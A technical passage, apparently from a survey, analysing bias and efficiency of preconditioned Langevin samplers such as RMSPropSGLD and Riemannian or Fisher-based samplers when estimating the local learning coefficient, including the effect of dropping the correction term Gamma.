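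Smaller angles also make RMSProp less effective. If the steep direction lies only 10 degrees from the w₁ axis, RMSProp reduces the ratio from 10,000 to about 2,300, compared with 100 when the two are aligned.

With two weights, the worst RMSProp can do under these assumptions is to leave the ratio unchanged. With more weights it can make it worse. Suppose that the loss is

L = (w₁ + w₂ + 0.1 · (w₃ + … + w₁₀₂))²/2,

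plus a weak extra curvature of 0.0003 in every direction. The steepest direction has curvature 3, so the ratio is about 10,000. RMSProp gives the hundred weights with small coefficients steps about ten times as long as the first two. Those hundred weights all push the same sum, so the steepest curvature in the rescaled units rises to about 12. The shallowest direction, in which w₁ increases and w₂ decreases, gains nothing. The ratio goes up to about 40,000, four times what it was.

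Hird and Livingstone found the same kind of harm with another diagonal preconditioner, the default in popular statistical software, which scales each variable by its standard deviation under the target. They measure difficulty by the condition number, the largest curvature of the negative log density anywhere divided by the smallest, because the known bounds on how long samplers take to mix grow with it. For one five-dimensional Gaussian with strong correlations, the diagonal preconditioner raised the condition number from about 4,400 to 8,100, even though it used the exact variances. They also ran a random-walk sampler on this target 100 times for 10,000 steps each. In three of the five dimensions, the chains without preconditioning had clearly larger effective sample sizes than those with the diagonal preconditioner. Preconditioning with a full matrix did best. Their example does not use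 RMSProp, but RMSProp has the same weakness on the loss with 102 weights. They advise anyone who suspects strong correlations to compare diagonal preconditioning with none.

Their theory also covers when a fixed preconditioner can work. If the curvature barely changes from place to place, a suitable full matrix brings the condition number close to 1. If the curvature changes a lot, there may be no suitable matrix. They give a two-dimensional target whose curvature along each axis varies over the same range, independently of the other axis. For this target, any fixed matrix that scales some directions more than others raises the condition number.

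Degenerate minima resemble the second case. In the earlier example L = u²v²/2, the curvature along each weight is the square of the other weight, so which direction is steeper depends on where the chain is. RMSProp has some advantage over a fixed matrix here because it updates its running average of squared gradients as the chain moves, with a delay of about a hundred steps. The theory does not cover this because it assumes that G is constant. It also assumes that the negative log density curves upward everywhere, which fails for this loss at the benchmark's β̃ and γ once both weights exceed about 0.004.

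How well steep and flat directions line up with individual weights in real networks is an empirical question, but the benchmark networks are a hard case for RMSProp. Hitchcock and Hoogland build each one by multiplying simple matrices of zeros and ones by random rotations and mild stretches, which spreads every steep or flat direction over many weights. In a wide layer, the gradient noise should then be nearly equal across weights, so RMSProp would give the whole layer roughly one step size. Any advantage it shows on these networks probably comes mainly from adjusting the step to the overall gradient size of each layer and network, and from limiting sudden large gradients.

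### A limit on sudden large gradients

The running average includes the current gradient before the sampler uses it. Since v is at least (1 − b)g² after the update,

|g| / √v ≤ 1/√(1 − b),

which is 10 for b = 0.99. The part of the drift that comes from the loss can therefore never move a weight by more than 5εβ̃ in one step, however large the gradient.

If one minibatch produces a gradient 100 times the usual size for the weight with a = 1 in the table, plain SGLD at ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸ moves that weight by about 0.0065, about 30 times the typical noise in a step. RMSPropSGLD moves it by about 0.00065. The large gradient also raises √v tenfold, which shrinks both the drift and the noise in the steps that follow. The excess in v takes about 460 steps to decay to the usual level of v.

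This matters most where the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance from the minimum, as it does in deep linear networks. There, plain SGLD can overshoot, land where the gradient is larger, and overshoot by more at the next step until the numbers overflow. The limit interrupts this process but does not guarantee accuracy, because while the drift is at the limit, it is no longer proportional to the gradient and the chain does not follow the target distribution. The limit also grows with ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴ it is 36 per weight per step, which is too large to offer any protection.

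It also does not apply to the other two terms, the noise and the localisation drift. When a weight's gradient has been close to zero for a long time, G approaches 1/s and the standard deviation of the noise approaches √(ε/s). The localisation drift becomes unstable once εγ/s exceeds 4. With γ = 1 and s = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is ε = 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the flattest weights can set the upper limit on the base step, whereas in plain SGLD the steepest direction sets it.

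### Warm-up

Because v starts at 1, far above its eventual value for most weights, the sampler's steps start short and grow. If the squared gradients are negligible, v after t steps is bᵗ. At b = 0.99, v takes about 920 steps to fall to 10⁻⁴, where √v is 0.01 and G is about 100. For the weights in the table, the initial value decays to the level of the noise after about 620 steps when a = 1 and 1,500 steps when a = 0.0001. An exactly flat weight takes about 2,300 steps to reach √v = s.

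The warm-up does no harm in a run of 50,000 steps that discards the first 45,000, but a chain of a few hundred steps ends before the warm-up does. After 200 steps, every weight with small gradients has G ≈ 2.7, whatever its curvature, so for these weights the sampler has been plain SGLD with a slowly growing step.

Li and colleagues start v at 0, so after the first update √v is only a tenth of the first gradient's size, and the loss drift starts at its limit for nearly every weight. A weight whose first gradient is almost zero gets a random kick of up to √(ε/s), which is 1 at ε = 10⁻⁵. This matters little to them because they start from random weights and discard early samples. An LLC run has to stay near w₀, and starting v at 1 protects it from such kicks.

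### The original experiments and a later variant

Li and colleagues wanted better predictions from networks that average over many sampled weights, and only their two smallest tests, both on non-degenerate targets, measure sampling accuracy directly. The first target was a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 0.16 and 1, aligned with the axes, which is the ideal case for a diagonal preconditioner. With 200,000 samples at each step size, RMSPropSGLD estimated the covariance more accurately than plain SGLD and produced less correlated samples, particularly at large steps. The second was a logistic regression with 14 features and 690 examples, where RMSPropSGLD recovered the weights more accurately, judged against a million samples from a more exact method.

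The larger tests measured classification error. On a logistic regression with 123 features, both samplers reached 14.85 per cent, but RMSPropSGLD took under 4,000 iterations and plain SGLD needed at least twice as many. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 1.24 per cent with RMSPropSGLD, 1.40 per cent with SGLD and 1.39 per cent with ordinary RMSProp training. A convolutional network had a test error of 0.45 per cent with RMSPropSGLD and 0.82 per cent with SGD.

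These results support faster mixing, but a sampler can predict well without having the right spread around a minimum, and the LLC estimate depends on that spread. For the MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the best tuned step size ε was 0.0005 for RMSPropSGLD and 0.5 for SGLD, which is 1,000 times larger. The same ε has a different effect in each sampler, so comparing them at equal ε gives little evidence about which is better.

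*Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Lange, Deng and colleagues, 2023) builds the preconditioner from the activations that enter each layer. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's inputs to a common mean and variance during training. The paper's method leaves the network unchanged and applies the equivalent rescaling to the gradient and the noise. It divides each weight's gradient by the variance of that weight's input, without a square root. The curvature along a weight grows in proportion to its squared input, so this removes all of the imbalance from differently scaled inputs, whereas RMSProp would remove only its square root.

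The method also subtracts the mean of each input, which ties each weight's step to that of the unit's bias. When an input has a nonzero mean, changing its weight has partly the same effect as changing the bias, so the loss has a tilted steep direction like the one in the 45-degree example. The method's matrix can correct for this tilt, unlike a diagonal matrix. It does not correct for correlations between different inputs or for differences in how strongly the units affect the loss.

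As printed, their algorithm makes the kind of mistake described earlier, scaling the drift and the noise inconsistently. When a layer has more inputs than the minibatch has examples, the algorithm divides the gradient by q², the ratio of inputs to examples. It should then divide the noise by q, but it divides it by √q. With 1,024 inputs and batches of 256, q is 2 and the noise variance is twice what it should be, which would roughly double the layer's contribution to an LLC estimate.

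Lange and colleagues tested their method on a 20-layer residual network that classifies images into 100 categories. It learned faster than SGLD at first, but the averaged models had almost identical final accuracies of 69.68 per cent for their method, 69.64 for SGLD and 69.59 for RMSPropSGLD. They could tune RMSPropSGLD to learn faster than SGLD or to match its final accuracy, but not both. An epoch took 18.1 seconds with SGLD, 19.0 with RMSPropSGLD and 21.8 with their method, so the RMSProp rule added about 5 per cent to the running time. They did not estimate LLCs, and like Li and colleagues they left out the correction for a changing G, arguing that the bias is small and controllable.

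## The dropped correction term and the bias it leaves

RMSPropSGLD changes its preconditioner G as it moves, which distorts the distribution it samples unless each step includes an extra drift, the correction term Γ. Common implementations set Γ to zero. The chain then spends too little time where its steps are long, mainly near the minimum, and the LLC estimate is too high. In the worst case, the estimate gives no information about degeneracy. Minibatch noise mostly determines how close a real run comes to that case.

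### Why a changing preconditioner needs an extra drift

Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024) give the intuition for this bias in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*. If a sampler doubles its step size in one region, it moves through that region faster and spends only about half as much time there. The sampled density in a region is proportional to the time the chain spends there, so it also falls by about half.

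In one dimension a short calculation makes this exact. Let π be the target density, U its negative logarithm and p the density that the chain actually samples. For small steps, the net flow of probability past a point x is proportional to

−G · U′ · p − (G · p)′.

The first part comes from the drift and the second from the noise, which carries probability from places where G · p is high to places where it is low. Once the chain has settled, the flow is zero everywhere, so (Gp)′ = −U′ · (Gp). The solution is Gp ∝ exp(−U) = π, and therefore

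p ∝ π/G.

Adding (ε/2) · Γ to each step, with Γ = G′, adds G′ · p to the flow. This cancels the G′ · p term in (Gp)′ and leaves p = π. With a diagonal preconditioner on many weights, Γᵢ is the derivative of Gᵢᵢ with respect to weight i, so any dependence of Gᵢᵢ on other weights adds nothing to Γ.

### The worst case: every minimum looks the same

Take the loss L = w^(2q), whose LLC is 1/(2q). Suppose that the sampler uses full-data gradients, no running average and a stability constant s of zero, and ignore the Gaussian pull. Then G = 1/|L′| and the chain samples

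p(w) ∝ |L′(w)| · exp(−β̃L(w)).

If we change variables from w to the loss t = L(w), then dt = |L′| dw, so the factor |L′| disappears and t has density proportional to exp(−β̃t). Its mean is 1/β̃, so the LLC estimate is 1 for every q. Under this sampler, the distribution of the loss no longer depends on the volume of low-loss weights, which carries the information about degeneracy.

If the loss is a sum of such terms over d weights, the estimate is d, which is twice the largest value the LLC can take.

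### The published argument for dropping Γ

Li and colleagues derived Γ for their sampler and then removed it to save computation. They argue that only the newest term in the running average v contains the current weights explicitly, so the derivative of G with respect to those weights carries a factor of 1 − b. They conclude that leaving Γ out adds at most a term of order (1 − b)²/b³ to the mean squared error of an average, which is about 10⁻⁴ at the default b = 0.99.

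The documentation of the sampling library SGMCMCJax, *SGMCMC samplers*, cites the paper's recommendation as its reason for setting Γ to zero. *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) also says that its preconditioned SGLD neglects Γ, and *Isotropic SGD* (2020) notes a similar omission in another adaptive sampler from 2016.

The first of the bound's two weaknesses is its constant. Li and colleagues assume that the first and second derivatives of the log-likelihood are bounded, and infer that v^(−3/2) times the second derivative is bounded too. But v^(−3/2) grows without limit as gradients shrink, and their lemma leaves out the stability constant that would prevent this. At the benchmark's batch size, a weight with curvature 10⁻⁴ has v ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the constant would have to be at least a million. The bound multiplies the square of that constant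 by 10⁻⁴, which makes it too large to guarantee anything near a flat minimum.

Rensmeyer and Niggemann identified a second, more basic weakness. When steps are small, the chain hardly moves in the time it takes to refresh the running average v, so the older terms in v depend on the current position almost as much as the newest one does. G is then effectively a function of position, and its full derivative is about 1/(1 − b) times what Li and colleagues calculated, so they bounded the distance to the wrong distribution. Even with their version of Γ included, the chain samples π · G^(−b) in one dimension. At b = 0.99, including it lowers the worst-case estimate for w² only from 1 to 0.995.

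Rensmeyer and Niggemann checked this by running Li and colleagues' TensorFlow code on a standard normal distribution, with exact gradients, b = 0.9, a step size of 10⁻⁴ and ten million steps. Their formula predicts a density proportional to |x|^0.9 · exp(−x²/2), which falls almost to zero at x = 0, where the true density peaks. The sample histogram matched this prediction. They did not estimate an LLC, but their density implies that this direction contributes 0.95 to it, when the correct value is 0.5.

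The test is deliberately close to the worst case. It has no minibatch noise, and the chain needs roughly 20,000 steps to relax, while the running average covers about the last ten.

### How minibatch noise limits the bias

In a real run, most of v can come from minibatch noise, as the earlier calculation for RMSProp showed. If that noise does not change with the weight's position, G is nearly constant and the bias is small.

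The size of the noise part depends on the data. Hitchcock and Hoogland use squared error without the factor 1/(2σ²), so the noise part is 2σ²a/m, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. The table's values are calculated from p ∝ π/G with their n and m, assuming that G follows the weight's position without delay. The correct contribution is 0.50 in every row.

| Label noise σ | Average squared slope ÷ noise part of v | Added to λ̂ |
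|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.502 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0 | no noise | 1.00 |

Dropping the correction term hardly changes the estimate when the label noise σ is near 1, but raises it by about a fifth when σ = 0.1. Larger batches increase this bias, since they reduce the minibatch noise that keeps G steady. This is a problem because larger batches are also the obvious way to reduce the minibatch error in plain SGLD.

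The last row describes a single weight. With many weights, errors in the other weights produce gradient noise even when the labels have no noise. In the noiseless linear regression discussed earlier, with λ̂ = 1,000 and batches of 500, this gradient noise lowers the contribution from 1.00 to about 0.59.

Noise protects the estimate only if it does not depend on the weight's value. If a model predicts w^q · x from an input x, its loss is proportional to w^(2q). The gradient noise caused by the labels is then proportional to |w|^(q−1), and so is 1/G once noise dominates v. The chain samples |w|^(q−1) · exp(−β̃w^(2q)), and the estimate is 1/2 for every q. The estimate no longer exceeds the LLC of an ordinary quadratic minimum, but it still does not distinguish a degenerate minimum from a quadratic one.

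This probably doesn't affect most weights in ordinary networks. When the other weights are fixed, the prediction is linear in any one weight in a deep linear network, and piecewise linear in a ReLU network. The label noise in that weight's gradient then depends on the other weights and not on its own value, so it contributes nothing to Γ. Weights that the network reuses in several places, or that pass through a normalisation layer, may be exceptions.

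### When the running average helps

The running average can also hold G steady, but only if the chain moves fast enough. For a quadratic loss with total pull k, the average of x² stops changing when k · E[Gx²] = E[G]. Rearranged, this gives

k · Var(x) = 1 − k · Cov(G, x²)/E[G].

The bias therefore comes only from the covariance between G and x² at the same step. When G is smaller where |x| is large, this covariance is negative and the chain spreads too widely.

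The average covers about the last 1/(1 − b) steps, or 100 at b = 0.99. If a weight relaxes in τ steps and G varies only a little, the delay reduces the covariance to τ/(τ + 200) of its value without delay. This removes more than 98 per cent of the bias for a weight that relaxes in 3 steps. For the steepest weight in the earlier RMSPropSGLD example, which relaxes in 690 steps, 78 per cent of the bias remains. For a weight that relaxes in 62,000 steps, practically all of it remains.

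So the small steps that control minibatch error also let G follow position. Lowering ε does not reduce this bias and may increase it, so agreement between estimates at different small step sizes is poor evidence that they are right.

### Using the same minibatch twice

RMSPropSGLD updates v with the current gradient before dividing that same gradient by √v. This causes a second bias, which Γ does not correct.

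When a weight is to the right of the minimum, the true slope pulls it left. A minibatch error that strengthens this pull makes the gradient larger, which raises v and shrinks the step, while an error that opposes the pull makes the gradient smaller and leaves the step longer. The average pull is therefore too weak. When noise dominates v and its errors are symmetric, the pull weakens by a fraction of about 1 − b, while the injected noise is nearly unchanged. At b = 0.99, the weight's variance rises by about 1 per cent and its contribution rises from 0.500 to 0.505. At b = 0.9, the variance rises by about 8 per cent.

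Dividing by the previous step's v would remove this bias without extra computation, provided that the sampler draws each minibatch independently. But v must include the current gradient before the division to cap the drift when a gradient is suddenly large. At the default b, removing a 1 per cent error probably doesn't justify giving up this safeguard against divergence.

### Remedies

Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that multiplying Li and colleagues' Γ by 1/(1 − b) restores the right distribution as the step size goes to zero. The term needs second derivatives of the loss, which they estimate would roughly double the time and memory of each step. For a diagonal G, it needs the diagonal of the Hessian, and one extra pass gives only a random estimate of that. At finite step sizes, if the chain crosses its target within the averaging window, G barely changes, so the rescaled Γ corrects for a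 dependence that isn't there and pushes the estimate too low. Rensmeyer and Niggemann suggest that Γ might take less computation for the batch normalisation preconditioner of Lange and colleagues, which does not depend on gradients.

Raising b lengthens the window and holds G steadier, but the window has to be long compared with the slowest relaxation time. With b = 0.9999 the window is 10,000 steps, and a weight that relaxes in 62,000 steps still keeps about three quarters of its bias. Hitchcock and Hoogland also start v at 1. At this b, v would take about 62,000 steps to fall to the noise level of a weight with curvature 1, which is longer than their whole run of 50,000 steps. A very long window therefore needs a better starting value for v.

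A large stability constant s makes G nearly constant. In the noiseless quadratic with a = 1, s would have to be about 0.027 to reduce the contribution from 1.00 to 0.55. As described earlier, an s that large also undoes much of the preconditioning.

The simplest fix is to let v adapt during burn-in, then freeze it before recording any losses. With G constant, Γ is zero and the current minibatch no longer affects the step size. The sampler becomes plain SGLD in rescaled units, so an inaccurate frozen v only slows mixing or adds step-size error.

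*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) uses a version of this. It estimates a preconditioner from a few batches (32, say) with the weights fixed, then holds the preconditioner constant for about one pass through the data before estimating it again. Rensmeyer and Niggemann object that, as the step size goes to zero, repeated re-estimation gives the same biased process as updating at every step. The covariance formula suggests that the interval between estimates must be much longer than the relaxation time. Rensmeyer and Niggemann add that the 2020 method avoids the problem mainly because it uses one number per layer, which stays almost constant throughout the run. *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), which concerns a different family of samplers, sets each weight's scale from the spread of samples found during warm-up.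 An RMSProp-like preconditioner had given inconsistent results in preliminary trials.

Estimating v at w₀ before the chain starts is risky if w₀ is a degenerate point. Where two families of minima cross, a weight's gradient can be zero at w₀ for every example and grow as soon as the other weights move. A v measured there would give that weight the longest step the stability constant allows. Estimating v after some burn-in avoids this, but the chain then needs time to move away from the biased distribution it sampled while v was still adapting.

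The theory of adaptive MCMC, which covers samplers that tune themselves as they run, explains why freezing v is safe. Its standard convergence result requires that each fixed setting of the sampler leave the target distribution unchanged, that the change in the update rule from one step to the next shrink to zero (diminishing adaptation), and that the time to converge stay bounded in probability across the settings the chain visits. RMSPropSGLD with a fixed b violates the second condition, because v keeps fluctuating by about 1 per cent per step however long the run. Freezing v satisfies it immediately. The first condition holds only approximately, since SGLD has step-size and minibatch errors even with a constant G.

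*Bayesian Sparse learning with preconditioned stochastic gradient MCMC and its applications* (2020) uses a gradual version. It describes the error from a constant b as a permanent bias, and instead sets b at step k to 1 − c₁(c₂ + k)^(−r), with r between 0.5 and 1, so that b approaches 1. The paper wrongly justifies this schedule with Li and colleagues' bound, but the schedule does give diminishing adaptation because it makes each update of v smaller than the last.

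Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample from the distorted density and correct for it afterwards. Their sampler uses a single step size for all weights, which shrinks when the overall gradient is large, and weights each sample in proportion to its step size. If p ∝ π/G, weighting by G gives back π. This works in any number of dimensions when G is a single number, but not in general when G has a separate value for each weight. With only one step size, the method cannot even out steep and flat directions. The proof that its error shrinks in proportion to the step size assumes that the gradient grows no faster than linearly, which is not true of deep linear networks.

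On MNIST, their sampler matched plain SGLD under a Gaussian prior and did slightly better under a prior that favours sparse weights, with 98.12 per cent accuracy against 98.03. It also stayed stable at step sizes where SGLD diverged. They did not compare it with RMSPropSGLD. Their formula for the MNIST predictions is an unweighted average, although their theory calls for a weighted one.

*AdamMCMC* (2023) instead proposes steps based on Adam, a relative of RMSProp with momentum, and accepts or rejects them. The paper proves that the sampler has the correct invariant distribution, but not that it converges to that distribution.

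### What has been tested, and a candidate explanation

No published study appears to compare corrected, uncorrected and frozen preconditioners on an LLC estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested only the uncorrected version that keeps adapting. Rensmeyer and Niggemann proposed the rescaled Γ but ran only the existing algorithms. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that turning layerwise preconditioning on or off made little difference in Bayesian neural networks, but it concerns predictions, not the spread around a minimum. Repeating the small-network test of Furman and Lau with RMSPropSGLD in place of plain SGLD would measure the bias directly.

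Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSPropSGLD and their Adam-like sampler systematically overestimate the LLC at less degenerate points, and they have no explanation. The dropped Γ may be the cause, though this is untested. Dropping it pushes estimates upward, and it affects these two samplers but not the three in their benchmark that use a constant preconditioner. However, the bias would be well under 1 per cent if their label noise σ is near 1, and they do not list σ among their settings. The dropped term also does not by itself explain why the overestimation is weaker at more degenerate points, though slow exploration there could lower the estimates enough to hide the bias.

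Rerunning the same networks at the same step sizes, but with v frozen halfway through burn-in, would help show whether the dropped correction term causes the overestimate. If the overestimate persisted, ordinary step-size and minibatch error would be the more likely cause. If it shrank, repeating the runs with several values of σ would show whether it grows as label noise falls, as predicted in the table.

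## Curvature-matrix and Riemannian Langevin samplers

A diagonal preconditioner rescales each weight separately, so it cannot rescale along steep directions that combine several weights. A full matrix can rescale along any direction. Curvature-matrix samplers compute this matrix from the curvature of the loss, and Riemannian samplers recompute it as the chain moves. Near a quadratic minimum, the right matrix makes every direction relax at the same rate. Where flat directions cross, no constant matrix works well, and a matrix that changes with the chain's position needs the correction term Γ.

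### Distance in weight space

A metric defines distance near each point w with a positive definite matrix M(w), so that a small displacement δ from w has squared length δᵀM(w)δ. If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary distance. Statisticians usually choose the Fisher information matrix F(w), whose (i, j) entry is the average, over data drawn from the model, of the product of the log-likelihood's derivatives with respect to weights i and j. Under this metric, two settings of the weights are far apart when their predictions are easy to distinguish.

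Girolami and Calderhead (2011), in *Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods*, illustrate this with a normal distribution of unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two nearby parameter settings is proportional to (δμ² + 2δσ²)/σ², so shifting the mean by 1 changes the distribution much less when σ is 40 than when σ is 2. In their simulations, plain Langevin steps had nearly the same length everywhere, so they were inefficiently short when started at σ = 40 and overshot badly when started at σ = 2. Steps scaled by the metric avoided both problems.

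Riemannian Langevin dynamics gets this scaling by setting the preconditioner G to the inverse of M at the current point. (Girolami and Calderhead write G for the metric itself.) With U again the negative logarithm of the target density, one step is

Δw = −(ε/2) · G∇U + (ε/2) · Γ + √ε · G^(1/2) · η, with Γᵢ = Σⱼ ∂Gᵢⱼ/∂wⱼ.

The 2011 paper has a different correction term. Xifara, Sherlock and colleagues (2013), in *Langevin diffusions and the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm*, found that this term lacks a factor of 1/2 and refers to a density measured against the manifold's volume instead of ordinary volume. The two mistakes cancel in one dimension and when the metric is the Hessian of some function, as in logistic regression, but not in general. For example, when a two-weight metric has diagonal entries f(w₂) and 1, the 2011 drift leads to sampling from π · f(w₂) instead of the target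 π.

Girolami and Calderhead's sampler accepts or rejects each step, so the wrong drift makes it less efficient but does not bias its samples. On a model with three unknown parameters, correcting the drift raised the effective sample size for one of them from 1,274 to 1,640. SGLD has no accept-reject step, so the wrong drift would bias an LLC estimate.

Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, give a general rule that prevents such mistakes. Let z be the sampler's state, meaning the weights and any extra variables such as momentum, and let the target be proportional to exp(−H(z)). The recipe is

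dz = [−(D + Q)∇H + Γ] dt + √(2D) dW, with Γᵢ = Σⱼ ∂(Dᵢⱼ + Qᵢⱼ)/∂zⱼ.

dW is the random noise over a short time dt. D is a positive semidefinite matrix that sets the size of the noise. Q is a skew-symmetric matrix (Qᵢⱼ = −Qⱼᵢ) that adds motion without noise, as in samplers with momentum. Ma and colleagues prove that every such D and Q leave the target distribution unchanged. They also prove the converse: under a mild condition, every continuous Markov process with that stationary distribution has this form. To check a new sampler, it is enough to find its D and Q.

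The Riemannian step above corresponds to z = w, Q = 0 and D = G/2. Replacing the full gradient with a minibatch gradient gives stochastic gradient Riemannian Langevin dynamics, which Patterson and Teh introduced in 2013 for parameters that are probabilities. Ma and colleagues used samplers of this family to find topics in Wikipedia articles, and the Riemannian versions clearly outperformed the others at similar running times. The Fisher matrix in that model is diagonal, so using it adds almost no computation.

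The paper's discrete update rule for the Riemannian sampler reverses the sign of Γ by placing it inside a bracket that the update subtracts, so implementations should take the sign from the general formula. In one dimension, the reversed sign gives the density π/G², which is further from the target than the π/G that results from dropping Γ. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the rule with the correct sign.

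### One relaxation rate near a quadratic minimum

Suppose that the loss is quadratic around w₀ and that the model can represent the data, so that F equals the Hessian. The gradient of U is then (β̃F + γI)x, where x is the displacement from w₀ and I is the identity matrix. With

G = (β̃F + γI)⁻¹,

the drift is −(ε/2) · x. Every direction shrinks by the same factor 1 − ε/2 per step, whatever its curvature and however many weights it crosses, and relaxes in about 2/ε steps.

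The one-direction formula for plain SGLD applies again, with G = 1/k in each direction. At the benchmark's settings, the minibatch error in a curved direction is about 36ε, so a tolerance of 10 per cent allows ε = 0.0028. Every direction, including the exactly flat ones, then relaxes in about 720 steps, so a run of 50,000 steps covers about 70 relaxation times. Directions with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 add 0.55, 0.55 and 0.48 to λ̂. RMSPropSGLD gave 0.55, 0.50 and 0.35 for the same curvatures, and only when each direction lined up with a single weight.

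A sharper minimum increases the noise error in plain SGLD and, less strongly, in RMSPropSGLD. With the Fisher matrix, every direction whose β̃a is well above γ has the same percentage error, so sharpness no longer affects the error in those directions.

At a degenerate minimum, F is singular because some directions have zero Fisher information. Adding γI provides damping that makes the matrix invertible, and it needs no separate tuning because γI is the curvature of the Gaussian prior already in the target. Girolami and Calderhead had already added the curvature of the log prior to the Fisher matrix in their metric. But γI depends on the choice of coordinates. Under the ReLU rescaling described earlier, β̃F transforms to match and γI does not, so the estimate can still change through directions where β̃a is not much larger than γ.

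Titsias (2023), in *Optimal Preconditioning and Fisher Adaptive Langevin Sampling*, gives a separate argument for a matrix of this kind. Longer jumps cause more discretisation error, so he limits the average squared jump and looks for the constant G that permits the largest step size within the limit. The average squared jump is

ε · tr(G) + (ε²/4) · tr(GJG),

where tr is the trace and J is the average of ∇U∇Uᵀ over the target distribution. If tr(G) is held fixed, a G proportional to J⁻¹ makes the jump smallest. J averages over weights with the data fixed, whereas F averages over data with the weights fixed, so J is a single matrix for the whole target. It also equals the average Hessian of U. On a quadratic minimum this is β̃F + γI, and the two choices coincide.

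Titsias's sampler learns J from its own chain's gradients, which takes memory and time proportional to d² at each step. It outperformed a standard adaptive sampler and a position-dependent Riemannian one in several experiments. *Efficient Bayesian Sampling with Langevin Birth-Death Dynamics* (2025) estimates J from many parallel chains. In an LLC run, minibatch noise would add about 145β̃F to the estimate of J, which would make steps in flat directions about 145 times too long relative to steps in curved ones. Adding 145γ to the diagonal would restore the balance.

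### Where flat directions cross

A harder test is the loss L = u²v², which is twice the earlier example of two crossing lines of minima. Its Hessian is zero at the origin, where they cross. Off the axes the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so it cannot serve as a metric. The Fisher matrix cannot be negative. For a model that predicts uv · x, with unit label noise and inputs x of mean square 2, it is

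F = 2 · [[v², uv], [uv, u²]].

Suppose the chain starts at the origin with γ = 1 and keeps the matrix it computes there. F is zero at the origin, so G is the identity and the sampler is plain SGLD with ε = 0.0028. Each step moves the chain by about 0.05 along each axis. At a point on the u axis, the curvature along v is 2u². Steps along v become unstable once |u| exceeds 0.1, which happens after about four steps.

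Measuring F at a point on the u axis doesn't help. At u = 0.1, G shortens the steps along v by a factor of about 1,450, which works on that arm of the cross. On the other arm, v is the flat direction, and the sampler would need about a million steps to relax along it. Steps along u would again be unstable there beyond |v| = 0.1.

Titsias's matrix has a different problem. Swapping u and v, or changing the sign of either, leaves the target unchanged, so J has equal diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The best constant matrix by his criterion is therefore a multiple of the identity, which gives plain SGLD again. The diagonal entries of J are about 21,600 at the benchmark's β̃, so with ε = 0.0028 the Gaussian pull would need about 16 million steps to act along either arm. Freezing the preconditioner after burn-in cannot solve this, because the chain would not reach the right distribution within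 a normal run.

A metric recomputed at the chain's current position handles both arms, but it makes the correction term Γ large. On the u axis, Γ along u is −2β̃u/(2β̃u² + 1), or about −1/u once |u| is well above 0.003. At u = 0.1 this is −10, while the Gaussian pull is −0.1. Γ moves the chain towards the crossing, where the low-loss region is widest.

Dropping Γ causes two errors. First, the chain's position along an arm settles into a Gaussian of spread 1, without the extra weight near the origin. Second, the product uv shrinks slightly at every step, because the noise moves the chain mainly along curves of constant uv but each step is a straight line. A move of δ in u and −δv/u in v changes the product from uv to uv − δ²v/u. A calculation with exact gradients and small steps gives an estimate of about 0.10, while the correct sampled distribution gives 0.43 and the true λ is 0.5. Dropping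 Γ greatly lowers the estimate in this example but raises it in RMSPropSGLD, so the sign of the error depends on the metric.

The matrix also goes out of date quickly. If the sampler computes it at u = 0.01 and still uses it at u = 0.5, about 90 steps later, the steps along v are already unstable. Computing Γ requires derivatives of F, and therefore second derivatives of the network's outputs. *Efficient Langevin sampling with position-dependent diffusion* (2025) gives an update rule for samplers with changing G whose step-size error is second order, but minibatch noise causes more error at the benchmark's settings.

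### Approximations for larger networks

The full matrix is too large to store and invert for all but small networks. With 100,000 weights, it has 10¹⁰ entries, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. The methods that need less memory and computation differ mainly in which part of the matrix they keep. The table compares them for one layer with 1,200 inputs and 1,200 outputs, which has 1.44 million weights.

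| Matrix | Numbers stored | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fisher | 2.1 trillion | inverting a matrix with 1.44 million rows |
| K-FAC | 2.9 million | inverting two matrices with 1,200 rows |
| Shampoo | 2.9 million | taking roots of two matrices with 1,200 rows |
| Quasi-Newton, 10 past steps | 29 million | about 40 operations per weight per step |
| Monge | 1.4 million | a few operations per weight per step |

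**Fisher scoring.** *Bayesian Posterior Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Fisher Scoring* (Ahn, Korattikara and Welling, 2012) preconditions with F. Near a minimum, minibatch noise has nearly the same shape as F, so the sampler injects less noise and lets minibatch noise supply the rest. In the quadratic calculation above, the injected noise would fall to zero at ε ≈ 0.028, where every direction relaxes in about 70 steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proves that, under its assumptions and with a perfect estimate of the noise, this method samples the exact posterior even at a finite step size. It also derives diagonal and single-number versions, which avoid storing the full matrix.

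Ahn and colleagues explain that at fast mixing rates the method samples a normal approximation to the posterior. This is a problem for LLC estimation because the approximation describes the curvature at a minimum, while the LLC of a loss like w⁴ comes entirely from higher-order terms. At slow mixing rates the method behaves like preconditioned SGLD and loses most of its speed.

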